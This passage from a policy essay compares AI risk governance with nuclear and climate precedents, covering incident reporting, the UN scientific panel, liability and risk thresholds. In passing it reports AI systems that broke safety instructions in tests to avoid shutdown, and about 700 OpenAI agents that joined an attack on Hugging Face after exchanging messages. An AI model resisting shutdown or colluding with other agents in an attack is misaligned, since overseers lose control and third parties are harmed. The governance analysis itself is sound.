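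California's definition of an incident covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and covers deception of the developer only outside tests designed to provoke it. A break-in that happened during a test and hurt nobody might not qualify. Hatz describes a proposal by Ortega that developers decide in advance which events they will report, as nuclear operators and airlines do. The list should include near misses, because they are the only evidence about tail risks available before a catastrophe.

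Two obstacles remain. Developers cannot monitor models that other people have downloaded, so reports will mostly cover systems that companies run themselves. Governments also need people who can understand the reports, but the United Nations panel finds that even most advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up.

### Assessments that state the worst case

The IPCC can describe unlikely outcomes because thousands of studies use the same physical quantities, such as metres of sea-level rise. AI now has two international assessments of its own. One of them, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), reviews research on the risks of general-purpose AI. It was published on 3 February, cites 1,451 references and had over 100 independent contributors, according to a summary of the same title by BISI, a British research institute (2026). Contributors include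 Hinton, who signed the extinction statement, and Arvind Narayanan, who criticised that statement with Lazar and Howard.

The other is the UN's scientific panel. According to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington, the General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three years, and they will report annually. Bengio, another signatory of the extinction statement, co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist known for her work on disinformation. Four people, including Bengio, worked on both assessments, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

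The panel's first report, in July, covers both present harms and catastrophic risks, including sexual deepfakes, deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs, and AI systems that broke safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. It also uses the International AI Safety Report's term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that proof of a danger may arrive too late to act on.

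Governments approve the IPCC's summaries but not the panel's text, so no delegation can soften what the panel writes. Members had to reach only broad consensus and did not have to endorse every point. But the General Assembly barred the panel from assessing military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons and a state's use of AI to make biological weapons, which leaves a large gap in its account of tail risks.

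The panel describes the worst case only loosely, warning that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In a statement that the United Nations (2026) published with the report, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its abilities grow. The same is true of many technologies, so the statement does not help a government decide how much to spend. The IPCC also gave no probability with its sea-level warning, but it did give a height that planners could use.

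The panel could adapt Sharpe's proposal to choose a disaster first and then track its probability over time. It already reports something close to this for computer attacks. On CyberGym, a test in which agents must reproduce known software flaws, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. A yearly graph of several dangerous abilities, each with a level that governments had agreed was dangerous, would show how quickly AI was approaching those levels, even if nobody could estimate the probability of a disaster. The panel promises a full report in 2027 and shorter briefs in between, which suits AI's pace better than the IPCC's cycle of six or seven years.

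### Joint benefits

In some countries, the benefits of cleaner air alone can justify climate policy, because the same chimneys emit soot and carbon dioxide and researchers can estimate the deaths from soot. In AI, a few causes also produce both chronic harms and tail risks. The clearest is faulty software, which thieves already exploit and which an AI system or its user could one day exploit to disable a power grid.

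Developers have begun to use AI to find such faults. The United Nations panel reports that security fixes to the Firefox web browser rose from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, after its engineers began using advanced models. One model found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. An attacker with the same model could find the same flaws, so the gain depends on defenders finding them first.

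Repairing software also works no matter who builds the dangerous model. Researchers at GovAI, a think tank, argue that controlling which systems people develop gets harder as the number of developers grows, and they urge societies to adapt as well as trying to control development. Climate campaigners once dismissed such advice as surrender, and *Notes from the other existential risk* urges AI safety advocates not to do the same.

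For other AI measures, the joint benefit is mostly unproven. Governments, companies and other bodies use more than 40 types of instrument to govern AI, and the UN panel found that they rarely measure the real effects. Some have no measurement tools, and others count only inputs. Until someone measures how much an audit or a code of conduct reduces fraud or bias, nobody can say that its everyday gains cover its cost, and supporters may be tempted to justify it by appealing to the risk of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure either.

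### Numerical safety goals

The NRC's 1986 goals work because engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts and because the agency can refuse a licence. If a government applied the NRC's limit for prompt deaths, 5 in 10 million per person per year, to an AI catastrophe that killed 5 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people, the yearly chance of the catastrophe would have to be below about one in 1.2 million. Ord's estimate of 10% a century is roughly one in 950 a year, more than a thousand times that limit.

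No company could show from its record that it met the limit, because even with no failures it would need about 3.6 million years of operation to be 95% confident. Combining the failure rates of separate safeguards, as reactor engineers do, works badly for AI because failures are likely to have a common cause. If each of OpenAI's 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of joining the attack on Hugging Face, about 12 would have joined. About 700 did, after exchanging thousands of messages.

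AI developers use capability thresholds instead. For example, a company might decide that a model needs stronger safeguards before release if it could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends first setting an acceptable level of risk and using it to choose the capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on those thresholds because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. The UN panel found that companies still define their own thresholds, with no standard tests or outside verification. Hatz describes a stricter proposal from Wasil and colleagues, modeled on nuclear regulation, that would require a developer to show its risks are below a set limit before going ahead.

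Governments have used computing power as a simpler trigger. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. Officials can check this number easily, but it measures the size of the training run rather than the model's danger. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that it ignores how people use a model after release. A threshold can also be removed quickly, as Biden's was when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

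Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators should sometimes act before they can estimate a risk at all, for example when early test results suggest a dangerous ability. They compare this with closing borders in a pandemic, which works only before the virus has spread. When harm multiplies, each month of delay adds more damage than the last, while the cost of a precaution rises steadily. Suppose, for illustration, that a suspected fault, if real, has already done $1 million of damage and the total will double every month, and that stopping it costs $5 million a month. The fault would add $1 million of damage in the first month but $8 million in the fourth, when the precaution would still cost $5 million.

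| Time the precaution stays in place | Cost | Damage prevented if the fault is real | Chance of a real fault at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $30 million | $63 million | 48% |
| 12 months | $60 million | $4.1 billion | 1.5% |

The argument is sound for harms that multiply, such as a fault that spreads between connected systems. It is not a reason to act quickly on harms that grow slowly. A regulator would also learn more each month and could drop a precaution that proved unnecessary.

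### Pooled liability and compensation

The Price-Anderson Act can pool the cost of a reactor accident because there are few operators, all are licensed, and everyone knows whose reactor failed. AI partly meets these conditions. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Most of these models came from private companies, some of which are rich enough to pay large claims.

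When a company runs a model on its own computers, it keeps logs that often let investigators trace an intrusion to the model within days. Doctors cannot trace an individual cancer to fallout in this way, so the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) compensates people who lived downwind of nuclear tests without requiring them to prove what caused their cancer. In AI, this approach would be more useful for harms that are hard to trace, such as fraud committed with a model that anyone can download.

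Kierans and colleagues propose that AI companies share another duty of nuclear operators, who are liable for harm that intruders cause if the operators' security was inadequate. A developer with inadequate security would then be liable for some of the harm a thief did with its stolen model. Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force. In 1932 an American court held a tugboat's owners liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio. Few tugs carried one, but the court found the owners liable because a radio cost little compared with the cargo. A court could likewise find that an AI company should have taken a cheap precaution, even if its rivals had not.

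Kierans and colleagues see the Price-Anderson cap on nuclear liability as a way to encourage companies to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily in return for the cap. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, because reactor operators need a licence and have never been free to ignore the NRC's standards. A cap on AI liability without a licence requirement would limit what companies owe and leave the public with the worst losses. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a liability cap does not limit the harm itself.

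Nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation after human extinction. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes harm that a company can pay for, and the case shows that the company also risked a much larger harm, courts could add punitive damages for the larger risk. If a break-in did $2 million of damage and the company had run a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, the added sum could be $100 million. A judge would have to accept an estimate of the larger risk, and experts would disagree about it by factors of a hundred or more. Still, the proposal is a direct way to make a company pay for risking a catastrophe that has not happened.

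Legislators have done little with these ideas. The European Commission abandoned its proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025. The certification scheme from Kierans and colleagues and the damages Weil suggests remain proposals.

### The six practices compared

| Practice | What made it work elsewhere | Fit to AI | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget shares | One board controls the money and counts it in one unit | Poor for companies, better for a new public fund | OpenAI reportedly never delivered the computing power it promised its safety team |
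| Institutions useful every day and in emergencies | Routine work uses the same staff and equipment as an emergency | Good for computer security, weak for bias | Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its agents |
| Assessments that state the worst case | Many studies measure the same physical quantities | Partial, because the evidence ages fast and the worst case has no agreed measure | Two international assessments appeared in 2026, and the UN panel may not cover military uses |
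| Counting joint benefits | One cause produces both harms, and researchers can measure the everyday gain | Good for repairing software, unproven for most other measures | Firefox fixed 423 security flaws in one month, but few AI rules have measured effects |
| Numerical safety goals | Engineers know how often parts fail, and a regulator can refuse a licence | Poor for probabilities, workable for capability thresholds | Companies set their own thresholds without outside verification |
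| Compensation and pooled liability | Few operators, all able to pay, and a known source of harm | Good for accidents that a company can pay for, useless after extinction | Proposals only, and the EU dropped its draft directive |
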